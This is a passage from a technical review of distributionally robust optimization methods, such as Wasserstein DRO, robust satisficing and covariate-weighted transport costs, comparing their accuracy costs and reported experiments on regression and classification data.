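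Li and colleagues' worked example shows this. It amounts to absolute-error regression with a response of 1, a coefficient between 0 and 1, and a covariate that always equals 1 in the source. ERM chooses a coefficient of 1, as does DRO at any radius below 1. Robust satisficing chooses 1 − h. With h = 0.6, the regrets are:

| Covariate in the target | ERM and DRO | Robust satisficing |
|---|---|---|
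| −1 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 1 (no shift) | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Robust satisficing beats ERM only if the covariate rises above about 1.43 or turns negative. For any smaller shift, or none, its lower sensitivity adds more error than it removes.

The two robust methods can often reach the same models. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Wang and co-authors that, for convex problems, one can match τ to a radius so that the solutions coincide. In practice, the methods then differ in how the modeller uses knowledge about the shift to choose τ or the radius, and Li and colleagues compare two cases.

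A modeller who knows the size of the shift but not its direction can set the radius to that size. The matching τ is ERM's worst-case loss at that radius. The penalties are then about equal in large samples, and DRO has the lower bound because its ball contains the target distribution.

If the modeller knows the direction of the shift but has to guess its size, τ can be set to ERM's loss on the guessed target. Apart from sampling error, robust satisficing has a smaller bound than DRO when the guessed distance is at most 1 − k/L times the true distance. If k is 60% of L, for example, the guess must be no more than 40% of the true distance. When the guess is correct or too large, the bounds don't give a general ranking of the two methods. DRO then covers the target, but it has the larger penalty unless the shift follows the worst-case direction.

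All these rankings compare upper bounds, so Li and colleagues also ran simulations. The first simulation has two products with a mean demand of 50 each. Each unit of unmet demand costs 3 for one product and 5 for the other, and each unsold unit costs 1. Since unrestricted DRO of order 1 reduces to ERM for this loss, they let the adversary change only the mean demands.

When the size of the shift was known, DRO generally had lower losses than robust satisficing across 500 random directions, and robust satisficing did worse than ERM overall. DRO ordered more of the product with the costlier shortages, which helped a lot when demand for that product rose and did some harm when demand for the other rose. When the direction was known instead, robust satisficing could beat DRO if the shift favoured the product with the costlier shortages and its size was greatly underestimated.

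The second simulation has ten stores that stock goods before demand rises, then move goods between stores or place emergency orders at 30 per unit. When the guessed rise in demand was too small, DRO and robust satisficing generally had lower total costs than ERM, and robust satisficing did best if the guess was far too small. When the guess was too large and initial stock cost 5 per unit, DRO overstocked and did much worse than the other two methods. When initial stock cost 20 per unit, DRO could beat robust satisficing.

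### Which shifts justify the cost

The direction of a shift can matter more than its size. In the model y = x + r, suppose that an instrument records either x itself or a weakened signal of 0.3x. Switching from one to the other moves the covariate by 0.7 on average (root mean square). The table gives each model's accuracy cost on the training distribution and its regret after the switch, with unlimited data, fixed responses and a radius of 0.7:

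| Model | Cost before signal strengthens | Regret after | Cost before signal weakens | Regret after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0 | 5.44 | 0 | 0.49 |
| DRO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Ridge with weight ε² | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.64 |

If training data come from the weak instrument, ERM fits a coefficient of 3.3, which is far too large once the signal recovers. DRO and ridge regression both avoid this error. If the instrument weakens after training, the best coefficient rises from 1 to 3.3, so shrinking it beforehand increases the error. Robust training thus helps when the shift lowers the coefficients that predict best, for example because a covariate that barely varied in training later varies widely.

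The two cases also differ in the size of the shift, which is more than twice the standard deviation of the training covariates in the first and less than one standard deviation in the second. When the shift is below about a quarter of the smallest standard deviation in any direction, Nietert and Kuhn's results imply that no robust method can remove much regret. Above that threshold, ERM can fail badly, depending on the direction of the shift.

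DRO is reasonable protection against such a failure when there are few responses or the noise is concentrated in a few of them. When the noise is spread over many responses, the regret-based methods have much better guarantees. Even with one response, ridge regression with weight ε² usually shrinks less than DRO and may be enough for a modeller who only wants to predict nearly as well as possible on the target.

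The case for DRO is different for someone who must bear the whole loss. An insurer's reserves, for example, must cover large prediction errors even if no model could have avoided them. Worst-case risk is therefore the relevant quantity, and the break-even weight from the small-radius analysis applies.

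## Choosing which covariates the adversary may move

Most of the robust models so far charge the adversary the same price for moving any standardized covariate. This can be too cautious when some covariates are reliable, like age in the hospital records discussed earlier, and others can drift, like laboratory results. An adversary who can move both at the same price spends most of its budget on the covariate with the larger coefficient. If that is age, the robust model shrinks the age coefficient to guard against errors that won't happen, and makes less use of a good predictor. (Yes-or-no covariates raise a further problem, because they can't move by small amounts.)

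### A regression with one reliable covariate

Suppose y = x₁ + 0.3x₂ + r, where x₁, x₂ and r are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The first covariate is exact, and the second may drift. A weighted transport cost gives each covariate its own price:

$$d(x,x')=\sqrt{w_1^2(x_1-x_1')^2+w_2^2(x_2-x_2')^2}.$$

With the responses fixed and p = 2, the penalty becomes

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\theta_1^2/w_1^2+\theta_2^2/w_2^2}.$$

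This is the earlier penalty with drift scales of 1/w₁ and 1/w₂, so the harder a covariate is for the adversary to move, the less its coefficient is penalized. Letting w₁ go to infinity fixes x₁ and removes θ₁ from the penalty.

With unlimited data and a radius of 0.5, the robust model minimizes

$$\sqrt{1+(1-\theta_1)^2+(0.3-\theta_2)^2}+0.5\sqrt{\theta_1^2/w_1^2+\theta_2^2/w_2^2}.$$

When both covariates have the same transport cost, this reduces the length of the coefficient vector from 1.04 to 0.47. If the adversary cannot move x₁, θ₁ stays at 1. Raising θ₂ from zero would then lower the first term at a rate of 0.29 and raise the penalty at a rate of 0.5, so θ₂ stays at zero. The table also includes an intermediate case, where the transport cost for x₁ is three times that for x₂.

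| Model | Coefficients | Standard risk | Worst case if only x₂ moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | (1, 0.30) | 1.00 | 1.32 |
| Robust, equal prices | (0.45, 0.13) | 1.33 | 1.49 |
| Robust, x₁ three times as expensive | (0.84, 0.11) | 1.06 | 1.18 |
| Robust, x₁ fixed | (1, 0) | 1.09 | 1.09 |

The equal-price model does worse than ERM on undisturbed data and under the drift that can occur. Its adversary uses 92% of the squared budget to move x₁, so the model mostly guards against errors in x₁, which is exact. The two weighted models lose much less accuracy and protect against the drift that can occur.

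However, fixing a covariate doesn't always lower the accuracy cost at a given radius. If both true coefficients are 1, the cost is 0.33 whether or not x₁ is fixed, because the penalty removes the same length from the coefficient vector. With x₁ fixed, all of that length comes from θ₂. Fixing x₁ does improve protection when only x₂ moves. The worst case is then 1.87, compared with 2.10 for the model trained with both covariates equally easy to move and 2.25 for ERM. Alternatively, the modeller can keep the worst case at 2.10 and gain accuracy by fixing x₁ and training at a radius of only 0.11, which lowers the accuracy cost to 0.012.

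### Learning the prices from labelled data

If nobody knows which covariates can drift, the modeller has to estimate the transport cost of moving each one. Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2017), in *Data-driven Optimal Transport Cost Selection for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point out that earlier work used the data only to centre the ball, and propose using the data to set its shape as well.

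Their method borrows from metric learning, which fits a distance to examples of similar and dissimilar cases. In their classification experiments, two nearby points count as similar if they have the same label and dissimilar if they don't. The method then looks for a matrix Λ that keeps similar points close and dissimilar points apart under the distance

$$d_\Lambda(x,x')=\sqrt{(x-x')^\top\Lambda(x-x')}.$$

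Blanchet and colleagues show that a suitable weighted norm yields a form of ridge regression with a separate penalty for each coefficient. The distance defined by Λ serves as the transport cost, and cross-validation sets the radius ε. If Λ is invertible, the penalty is ε√(θᵀΛ⁻¹θ), so coefficients along directions that separate the classes are penalized less.

They reason that moves that strongly affect the predictions should have a high transport cost. They illustrate this with data along a curve that folds back on itself. Two points with different labels can be close in the plane but far apart along the curve, and a cost based on distance along the curve stops the adversary from moving points across the gap. They report that their method consistently outperforms a range of standard estimators on several data sets.

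Labels from a single setting can show which covariates predict well there, but not which will still predict well in other settings. In a set of photographs of waterbirds and landbirds where most of the waterbirds are in front of water, the background separates the classes almost as well as the bird does. Metric learning would assign a high transport cost to changing the background, so the adversary could change it very little, even though a waterbird photographed on land is the change most likely to occur. Metric learning is therefore better suited to problems where the sample is limited than to those where a predictor is unreliable.

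### Separating stable from unstable covariates

Data from several settings can show which relationships change. In *Stable Adversarial Learning under Distributional Shifts*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2020) use such data to learn a weight for each covariate. They assume the covariates divide into a stable set S and an unstable set V, where the expected response given S is the same in every setting and V adds nothing to the prediction once S is known.

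Their algorithm alternates between two steps. For given weights, it trains the model against an adversary who pays the weighted transport cost. It then adjusts the weights to reduce

$$\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in E}L_e+\alpha\,\max_{e,e'\in E}(L_e-L_{e'}),$$

where E is the set of training settings and L_e is the model's average loss in setting e. The second term penalizes a model that does well in one setting and badly in another. Every weight is at least 1 and the smallest equals 1. Ideally the stable covariates end up with very high weights and the unstable ones with weights near 1.

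Liu and colleagues prove that the weighted ball lies strictly inside the unweighted ball of the same radius. That alone doesn't guarantee a lower accuracy cost, as the example with two equal coefficients showed. The benefit depends on putting the high weights on the right covariates.

In the simplest test, y = 5S + S² plus noise, and V is a multiple of y plus noise. The multiple is 1 for 180 training points and −0.1 for the other 20, and it ranges from −2 to 2 in the test settings. ERM relies heavily on V and predicts poorly when the multiple changes. At a radius of about 4.5 (a squared budget of 20), ordinary Wasserstein DRO shrinks the coefficients on both S and V. Its error varies less between settings than ERM's but is much higher on average. The weighted method shrinks mainly the coefficient on V, and its error is the lowest and varies the least.

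In a second simulation, either one or five of the ten covariates are unstable. The unstable covariates are again noisy copies of the response and become less reliable in the test settings. The table gives average prediction errors in the first training setting and the last test setting. Invariant risk minimization, another method for data from several settings, trains a single predictor to be optimal in all of them.

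| Method | Five unstable: training | Five unstable: test | One unstable: training | One unstable: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| Invariant risk minimization | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Ordinary Wasserstein DRO | 0.28 | 1.17 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Weighted Wasserstein DRO | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Ordinary DRO did worse than ERM in all seven test settings, in both versions. Liu and colleagues attribute this to excessive pessimism. With five unstable covariates, the Euclidean penalty may also have led the model to rely on them. These covariates were noisy copies of the response, so the model could predict it with a small coefficient on each, which incurs a smaller penalty than larger coefficients on the stable covariates. This would explain why ordinary DRO matched ERM in the first training setting but did so badly when the copies became less reliable.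 With only one unstable covariate, it did only slightly worse than ERM.

Ordinary DRO did better when the spurious relationship came from selective sampling. With the strongest selection, its average test error was 0.53, compared with 0.57 for ERM, 0.48 for invariant risk minimization and 0.45 for the weighted method.

Liu and colleagues also used sale prices of houses in King County, Washington, with 17 covariates. They trained on houses built between 1900 and 1919 and tested on houses from six construction periods up to 2015. The weighted method had the lowest average error and the smallest variation between periods. It did worse than ordinary DRO and invariant risk minimization on the two oldest periods, where the shift was slight, but better than both from the third period on.

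The results on images are much weaker. The task was to assign a binary label to coloured handwritten digits. Colour matched the label in most of the training data, but the relationship was reversed in the test data. The weighted method was right for 57% of test images, ordinary DRO for 48% and ERM for 8.5%. Guessing would give 50%. Because the experiment flipped 20% of the labels at random, a classifier that used only the digit's shape could reach about 80%.

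The comparison also favours the weighted method in one respect. Outside the simplest test, Liu and colleagues chose the radius for ordinary DRO from a list whose smallest squared budget was 1, so they compared their method with ERM and strongly robust models but not with mildly robust ones, which usually lose much less accuracy.

### Using what related data have already shown

Sometimes the stable part of the relationship is a combination of covariates instead of a single one. *Representation-Aware Distributionally Robust Optimization*, whose method is called READ, represents such combinations by directions θ₁, …, θ_m. They might be coefficient vectors fitted to related data sets or the main factors in a large unlabelled sample. Moving a point along one of these directions costs extra:

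$$d(x,x')^2=\|x-x'\|^2+\sum_{j=1}^m\lambda_j\big(\theta_j^\top(x-x')\big)^2.$$

For Euclidean perturbations, the penalty on a coefficient vector β becomes ε times

$$\min_{\kappa}\sqrt{\Big\|\beta-\sum_j\kappa_j\theta_j\Big\|_2^2+\sum_j\frac{\kappa_j^2}{\lambda_j}}.$$

The model can build part of β from the known directions with a reduced penalty, and the rest of β gets the full penalty. Direction j gets the full penalty if λⱼ is zero and no penalty if λⱼ is infinite. In the two-covariate example, a single direction along x₁ with λ = 8 gives exactly the case where moving x₁ counts three times as much against the adversary's budget as moving x₂ by the same amount.

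The method assumes that the known directions matter for prediction and that the relationship along them carries over to new populations. Cross-validation on the target data sets the λⱼ, which limits the harm from useless directions. In simulations with 50 covariates and many candidate directions, *Representation-Aware Distributionally Robust Optimization* reports the lowest error for READ in all 12 settings. On future populations, READ's average error was 26% below that of ordinary DRO and 16% below that of the best competing transfer method. The simulation drew the future coefficients around a point in the span of the known directions, which favours any method that shrinks towards them.

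The application was to predict the levels of nine surface proteins in bone-marrow cells from the activity of 400 genes. The target sample for training and tuning had only 360 cells, while four other batches with 2,500 to 3,000 cells each supplied the directions. For more than half of the proteins, the share of variance explained was more than 0.1 higher with READ than with ordinary DRO. When the directions for each protein came instead from models for the other eight, READ beat ordinary DRO for all nine.

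Part of this gain comes from the extra data, which the ordinary DRO baseline did not use. The experiment shows that related data can offset the loss of accuracy in a small sample. It does not test protection against a later shift, because the test cells came from the same target batches as the training cells.

The theory for future populations concerns confidence regions, which are sets of plausible coefficients. READ makes the region narrower along the known directions and wider across them. This provably makes the region more likely to contain a future population's coefficients if those coefficients vary little along the true stable directions and the estimated directions are close to the true ones.

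### Intersecting two balls

A second data set can also restrict the adversary without weighting the covariates. Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls*, draw one ball around the training sample and another around an auxiliary sample, such as synthetic records or data from another region. The adversary may choose only distributions that lie in both.

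Suppose each sample is a single point in the plane, the points are 3 apart, and both balls have a radius of 2. The overlap is 1 wide along the line joining the points and about 2.6 across it, so the second ball mainly excludes distributions on the far side of the training sample. Here it also excludes the training sample, which is 3 away from the auxiliary one, so the adversary's set is centred on neither data set.

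To guarantee that the overlap contains the true distribution, the modeller needs an upper limit on the distance from that distribution to each sample, which sets the radius around the sample. For the auxiliary sample, this limit includes the difference between the two populations. The overlap is empty if the two radii sum to less than the distance between the samples. As the auxiliary sample grows, the second radius shrinks towards the difference between the populations but never below it. Selvi and colleagues conclude that the method is not useful when data are abundant.

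Duality now gives two prices, λ for distance from a training point and λ̂ for distance from an auxiliary point. For every pair of such points, the adversary solves

$$\sup_x\ \ell(\theta;x,y)-\lambda\|x-x_i\|-\hat\lambda\|x-\hat x_j\|.$$

For the logistic loss at p = 1, Selvi and colleagues prove that the full problem is NP-hard (no known algorithm solves every case efficiently), even with one training point and one auxiliary point. They instead solve a convex approximation that can leave out the auxiliary data if those data do not help.

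Selvi and colleagues' model also has to withstand an attack that moves each test point by a small known amount. On ten standard classification data sets, they used 15% of the records for training, 45% to fit a generator of synthetic auxiliary data, and the remaining 40% for testing. With attacks of Euclidean size 0.05, the intersected model had the lowest average test error on every data set. The same model with a single ball came second. Adversarial training on a mixture of the two samples came third, so extra data alone do not explain the result. They report similar results without an attack, which suggests that much of the gain comes from less overfitting.

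Wang, Chen and Wang (2024), in *Contextual Optimization under Covariate Shift*, intersect two balls for a different purpose. Their adversary changes only the distribution of the response at a given x, not the covariates. One ball surrounds an estimate from nearby training points, which is flexible but unstable where data are scarce. The other surrounds an estimate from a parametric model such as linear regression, which extrapolates more steadily but may have the wrong form. The method suits true covariate shift, where new inputs fall outside the training range, but it does not protect against errors in covariates measured by a faulty instrument.

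### When the excluded shift happens

All these methods preserve accuracy by ruling out some shifts, which helps only if those shifts don't occur. In the example where y = x₁ + 0.3x₂ + r, suppose the adversary can in fact move x₁ as easily as x₂. The model that treats x₁ as fixed drops x₂, so its worst-case risk is then 2.38, slightly higher than ERM's 2.32. The robust model that assumes both covariates are equally easy to move has a worst-case risk of 1.93.

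Fixing the wrong covariate is worse than weighting both equally. If the modeller fixes x₂ and lets x₁ move, the coefficients are 0.42 and 0.30. The standard risk is 1.33, the same as with equal weights, but the worst-case risk when only x₂ moves is 1.70, compared with 1.49 with equal weights and 1.32 for ERM.

Learned weights can go wrong in this way because they reflect only the changes in the training settings. An algorithm that compares two hospitals with the same laboratory machine may treat the test as stable, because nothing in their data shows that the machine's readings might drift. More patients from the same two hospitals would not help. The modeller would need data from a hospital with a different machine, or outside knowledge about the machine.

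Even correct weights can reduce accuracy when the test data differ little from the training data, as they did for the oldest houses in King County. *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-stable Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports the same trade-off in simulated and real data. Models restricted to stable relationships did better in the worst case, but models that also used unstable ones could do better on average, because a spurious predictor is still useful while its relationship with the outcome holds.

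Putting a large penalty on moving a trusted covariate, instead of fixing it, limits the damage if the covariate does shift. With a penalty on x₁ three times that on x₂, the worst case is 2.11 if both covariates can move and 1.18 if only x₂ can, compared with 2.32 and 1.32 for ERM. The penalized model loses 0.06 in accuracy. A large but finite penalty is therefore safer unless the modeller has strong outside evidence that the covariate cannot drift.

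### When the training data are corrupted

Weights on covariates do not help if the ball is centred on the wrong distribution. Suppose y = x + r, with x and r independent and of variance 1, but 1% of the training records are errors with x = 10 and y = −10. These errors almost exactly cancel the relationship in the other 99%. ERM fits a coefficient of −0.005, and its standard risk on clean data is 2.01 instead of 1.

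Robust training does not fix this. At p = 2, any radius above about 0.006 sets the coefficient to zero, which gives a standard risk of 2. No radius is large enough for the ball to contain the clean distribution unless the responses can move too, and then the radius would have to exceed 1.2, even though 99% of the records are correct.

An average budget makes this worse because the adversary moves points with large errors the most. Under the correct coefficient of 1, the bad records have residuals of −20, and the adversary uses about 80% of its squared budget on that 1% of the data. The model loses most of its accuracy and is protected mainly against further changes to records that were already wrong.

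Outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO addresses this by ignoring a small share of the mass when it measures the distance between distributions. If that share is at least 1%, a small radius is enough to include the clean distribution. The method also limits how spread out the allowed distributions can be, because the adversary could otherwise put the ignored mass arbitrarily far away and make the squared loss infinite. The ramp loss of Ho-Nguyen and Wright serves a similar purpose in classification.

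In the example, removing the bad records would restore the coefficient of 1, and robust training at a radius of 0.1 would then have an accuracy cost of only 0.01. But unusual records are not always wrong. If the 1% were real patients with a rare condition, ignoring them would improve the fit for everyone else but leave the model with no protection if such patients became more common. The modeller therefore has to use evidence about recording errors to decide what share of records to ignore.

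## What experiments on regression and classification data have measured

A robust model can beat ERM in an experiment, or lose to it, for reasons unrelated to protection against a shift. Four questions help to interpret the results:

- Which covariates changed at test time? If the labels or the response changed too, the result does not isolate the effect of perturbed covariates.
- How did the researchers choose the radius? Cross-validation picks the radius that predicts best on data like the training data. If zero is among the options, the robust method can fall back on ERM, so its accuracy cost rarely appears.
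- Did ERM have ordinary regularization? Robust training acts as a penalty, so it may beat an unpenalized model just by overfitting less.
- Did the researchers report the spread between repeated runs? Many of the differences below are small enough for chance to matter.

### One simulation for both tasks

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) uses the same simulated covariates for regression and classification. Five of the ten covariates are uniform between 0 and 1, and the other five are fair coin flips. The response is a nonlinear function of eight of the covariates, plus normal noise. For classification, the label indicates whether the response is positive.

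The experiments replaced between 0% and 25% of the training records with shifted ones. In regression, each shifted record had its five continuous covariates moved by fixed amounts of 0.15 to 0.3 and two of its binary covariates flipped with probability one half. The flips didn't change the distribution, because both values were already equally likely. The response came from a different function. In classification, shifted records had reversed labels. The shifted test sets contained twice the share of shifted records that the training sets did.

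Both methods trained a network with hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 units on 1,000 records, with a cap of 10 on how steeply the output could change. The robust method's adversary could move the response as well as the covariates, with half the radius for each. Cross-validation chose the radius from six values between 0 and 0.25. The table gives averages over 20 runs with 500 test records each, using squared loss for regression:

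| Shifted share in training | Test data | Error, ERM | Error, DRO | Accuracy, ERM | Accuracy, DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Undisturbed | 1.088 | 0.973 | 77.2% | 86.8% |
| 15% | Undisturbed | 1.197 | 1.116 | 79.8% | 85.2% |
| 15% | 30% shifted | 1.523 | 1.356 | 61.3% | 63.6% |
| 25% | Undisturbed | 1.290 | 1.217 | 81.3% | 83.0% |
| 25% | 50% shifted | 1.555 | 1.377 | 49.2% | 50.7% |

DRO also had the lower average error in every comparison with two other regression losses, the Huber loss and the quantile loss for the median.

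### Why DRO wins without a shift

Liu and colleagues do not explain why DRO does better even when neither the training nor the test data contain shifted records. The most likely reason is that it reduces overfitting. The network has about as many weights as there are training records, and apart from the cap on steepness, they describe no regularization tuned for ERM. Robust training adds a penalty on the loss gradient, which makes the fitted function smoother.

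The gain in regression is substantial. If the reported error is the mean squared error and the noise variance is 0.5, no model can have an error below 0.5. The excess risk is then 0.59 for ERM and 0.47 for DRO, which is about a fifth lower.

Their theory does not predict this gain. For squared loss, they bound the error by a term that shrinks as the sample size n grows, plus terms that increase with the radius. With ten covariates and a smoothness level of 2, the first term falls roughly as n^(−0.13), so doubling the sample reduces it by only about 9%. The bound shows that a sufficiently small radius does little harm, but it is always lowest when the radius is zero.

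The baseline has a more serious problem in classification. ERM's accuracy on undisturbed data rises from 77.2% to 81.3% as the share of reversed training labels grows from 0% to 25%, although wrong labels should not help a well-fitted classifier.

A third test set, in which they flipped half of the class 1 labels, suggests that the ERM network put far too many cases in class 1. Among the networks trained without shifted records, ERM had an accuracy of 44.6% on this set and DRO 61.3%. About two thirds of the simulated cases belong to class 1. Together with the accuracies on undisturbed data, this implies that ERM classified about 99% of the class 1 cases correctly but only about a third of the others, while DRO classified about 88% and 84% correctly. DRO's 9.6-point lead is therefore a poor measure of how much robust training improves on a properly tuned classifier.

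### What the shifted tests measure

In the regression results, DRO gives some protection against shifted records. When 15% of the training records are shifted, the shifted test set is 70% undisturbed records and 30% shifted ones. If the error is an average over records, the table's figures imply that the error on shifted records is about 2.28 for ERM and 1.92 for DRO. DRO's error is thus 16% lower on shifted records, compared with 7% lower on undisturbed ones.

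However, the direction of the shift favours DRO. The shifted response function drops one covariate's term and reduces the coefficients of two others, from 3 to 1 and from 4 to 2. The response therefore depends less on the covariates after the shift, so shrinking a model in advance helps. A shift that strengthened these effects could have favoured ERM.

The classification test does not measure protection against perturbed covariates. Reversing 30% of the test labels changes any classifier's expected accuracy from a to 0.7a + 0.3(1 − a). For the undisturbed accuracies of 79.8% and 85.2%, this gives 61.9% and 64.1%, close to the reported 61.3% and 63.6%. With half the labels reversed, every classifier has an expected accuracy of 50%. DRO's lead shrinks from 5.4 to 2.3 points because reversing 30% of the labels multiplies the expected difference between two classifiers by 0.4.

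Liu and colleagues describe the spread they report as a standard deviation, but it seems too small. It is 0.2 points for DRO's accuracy of 86.8%, whereas drawing a new test set of 500 records for each run would alone produce a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. The figures look more like standard errors of the mean, unless every run used the same test records. Some of the regression gains are also too small to distinguish from zero. With the quantile loss and 20% shifted training records, the gain on undisturbed data is 1.4%, with a reported spread of 3.9%.

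They also trained a small convolutional network on 3,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. They altered a share of the images by masking a square, adding a bright patch to one corner or adding noise to every pixel, and they swapped some labels between similar digits. DRO was more accurate than ERM in 17 of 18 comparisons, with average gains of about 0.5 percentage points for masking and 0.9 for the corner patch. The exception was pixel noise with the largest share of altered images, where ERM reached 78.1% and DRO 77.8%.

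### When deploying a model causes the shift

A credit-scoring experiment had the opposite result when there was no shift. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (Wang, Wang and Johansson, 2026) studies performative prediction, where people's reactions to a deployed model change the data. The experiment used a public set of loan records and a ridge-penalized logistic model of default. Applicants could change three covariates, including the number of open credit lines and the share of available credit in use, while others, such as age, stayed fixed.

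Each applicant moves these three covariates from x to x − sθ, where θ contains the covariates' coefficients and s is the strength of the reaction. The lender then retrains on the changed data, and the cycle repeats. Even at s = 100, robust training settled within ten rounds.

Wang and colleagues compared the accuracy of ERM, Wasserstein DRO and Kullback-Leibler DRO at strengths s from 0 to 80, reporting the results as curves. ERM was the most accurate when applicants did not react. At every positive strength, both robust methods were more accurate than ERM after applicants had reacted. As s rose, this protection lowered the robust classifiers' accuracy on the data from before the reaction.

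ERM probably did better here without a shift because there was less overfitting to reduce. A ridge-penalized logistic model with a modest number of covariates overfits much less easily than Liu and colleagues' network.

Shrinking the coefficients also makes the shift smaller. An applicant's score, the predicted log-odds of default, falls by s times the sum of the three squared coefficients. If the coefficients are half as large as under ERM, applicants move half as far and each unit of movement changes the score half as much, so the score falls by a quarter as much, for example by 0.5 instead of 2. In a Wasserstein ball, by contrast, the size of the possible shift does not depend on the model.

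Wang and colleagues also found that the accuracy of Wasserstein DRO after deployment improves as s rises. They attribute this to applicants moving into positions where a linear boundary separates defaulters from the rest more easily. But all applicants move by the same amount, so a linear boundary can separate them only as well as before, provided that it need not pass through the origin. The lender could undo the effect of the shift by lowering its cut-off score, because the order of the applicants stays the same. An ERM model with this adjustment would be a useful comparison for the robust models.

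The experiments set a penalty on the adversary for moving the data, rather than a radius. Wasserstein DRO had higher accuracy than ERM after deployment at every penalty tested. The gains were slightly smaller at higher penalties, where the robust model is closer to ERM.

### Data with yes-or-no covariates

Many data sets have covariates that take only a few values, such as whether a patient smokes. If robust training treats smoking as a continuous variable, the adversary can raise its value from 1 to 5, and the model then protects against a value that no patient can have.

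Belbasi, Selvi and Wiesemann (2023), in *It's All in the Mix*, instead count each category the adversary changes as a fixed distance. They prove that the resulting problem, unlike the continuous case, is not equivalent to ERM with a penalty on the coefficients. The number of constraints grows exponentially with the number of categorical covariates, but their algorithm adds only those that are needed. On data with 2,500 records and 30 covariates, three quarters of them categorical, the median solution time for the hinge loss was 1.2 seconds with this algorithm and 147 seconds with an equivalent formulation that did not use it.

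The experiments tested the method on eight classification and seven regression data sets from the UCI repository, a public collection of benchmark data. Each of 100 random splits used 80% of the records for training and the rest for testing. The comparison was then repeated with only half of the records available. The test data were not perturbed. The radius was chosen by cross-validation from 0, 0.00001, 0.001 and 0.1.

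Belbasi and colleagues included ERM both with and without a ridge penalty, which makes it possible to separate the effect of robustness from that of ordinary regularization. The table compares their robust model without a ridge penalty to each baseline, using logistic loss for classification and the Huber loss for regression. (The averages and medians were calculated here from their results.)

| Records available | Baseline | Squared error, median change | Classification error, average change |
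|---|---|---|---|
| All | Plain ERM | 0% | −0.8 points |
| All | ERM with ridge penalty | 0% | −0.6 points |
| Half | Plain ERM | −17% | −2.1 points |
| Half | ERM with ridge penalty | 0% | −0.6 points |

The regression column gives the median because one data set would otherwise dominate. It has 504 records and 111 coefficients for the covariates. With all records, plain ERM's squared error on it was 232,331, compared with 507 for the robust model and 480 for ERM with a ridge penalty. Robust training therefore looks extremely effective against plain ERM but is 6% worse than ordinary ridge regularization. (Belbasi and colleagues scaled the responses to between −1 and 1, so squared errors this large must be in other units, and only their ratios are meaningful.)

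The robust model did better relative to ridge in classification. With all records, it had a lower error than ridge-penalized ERM on seven of the eight data sets and tied on the eighth. The version that treats categories as ordinary numbers had an average error of 14.8%, the same as ridge-penalized ERM, while the version that treats them as categories averaged 14.2%. The matching averages fit the theory, because with continuous covariates and fixed labels, robust logistic regression of order 1 is a form of penalized ERM.

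In regression, adding a ridge penalty to the robust model helped more. With all records, the combination matched or beat ridge-penalized ERM on every data set. Its largest gain was 13%, on a car-import data set with 193 rows, and its other gains were below 1%.

Belbasi and colleagues mark which differences are statistically significant but report averages without their spread. Their test records come from the same data as the training records, so their results concern sampling error. The tests of models with intersecting Wasserstein balls, described earlier, also suggest that much of the gain on benchmark data comes from less overfitting.

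### Robust classification trees

The experiment that comes closest to measuring how much accuracy is lost by protecting against a real shift uses classification trees. A tree applies a series of threshold tests to the covariates and predicts a label at the end of each path. In *Learning Optimal Classification Trees Robust to Distribution Shifts*, Justin, Aghaei and colleagues (2023) choose the tree that classifies the most training records correctly after an adversary has changed their covariates. The adversary cannot change the labels and has a single budget for all records, as in a Wasserstein ball of finite order. The covariates are integers or categories, so the adversary can only change them in whole steps.

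The experiments tested the method on 12 UCI data sets with trees of depth two to five. Each setting had 5,000 test sets, generated by randomly changing the covariates of the original test records. The baseline was an ordinary tree with a penalty on its number of branches, tuned on held-out data.

The robust trees were generally more accurate on the shifted test sets. They improved average accuracy by up to 4.85 percentage points and the lowest accuracy across the 5,000 test sets by up to 12.48 points. The lowest accuracy comes from an unlucky random draw, not a deliberate attack. It can also be noisy because the smaller data sets have only about 10 to 25 test records, so misclassifying one more record lowers accuracy by at least 4 points.

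On undisturbed test data, the robust trees were on average 5 to 10 points less accurate at the budgets that worked best under shift. Even with the largest reported gain in average accuracy under shift, the robust tree has higher expected accuracy only if the shift is more likely than not. Whether to use these trees therefore depends mainly on how much the user values protection against unusually bad outcomes.

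The best budgets were much smaller than the shifts in the test data. If a record has six integer covariates, as in three of the data sets, and each keeps its value with probability 0.8, the random changes total 1.5 steps per record on average. Under Justin and colleagues' rule for how much budget each change uses, these changes would use about eight times the upper end of the best range. A smaller budget is enough because the adversary picks the most damaging changes, whereas most random changes don't affect the predicted label. In the earlier regression example, too, random noise did much less harm than a targeted perturbation of the same size.

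Larger budgets made the trees simpler. The median number of branching questions was four at the three smallest budgets and zero at the largest. A tree with no questions predicts the same label for everyone, like the zero model in regression. Some of the lost accuracy may come from unfinished optimization, because the solver had a two-hour limit and, at the larger budgets, often stopped far from a proven optimum.

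Justin and colleagues also tested cases where the covariates changed either more often or less often than the training budget assumed, and the gains were similar. This suggests that the method tolerates moderate errors in estimating the size of the shift. But they randomly split each data set into training and test records only once, so the results do not show how much the gains vary from split to split.

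### Image classifiers under an average budget

*Wasserstein Distributional Robustness of Neural Networks* (Bai et al., 2023) extends standard gradient attacks on image classifiers by replacing the limit on each image's perturbation with a limit on the average perturbation across images. The stronger attacks by Le and colleagues, described in the section on classification, show how much accuracy existing networks can lose under such a limit, but not how accuracy on unperturbed images changes with the training radius. Measuring that would require training the same architecture on the same images at several Wasserstein radii, with all other settings fixed.

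### Regression beside classification

The next table gives the robust model's performance relative to ERM. Regression errors and classification accuracies are on different scales, so percentages in one column are not comparable with points in the other.

| Experiment | Change at test time | Regression error | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, no shifted training records | None | 11% lower | 9.6 points higher |
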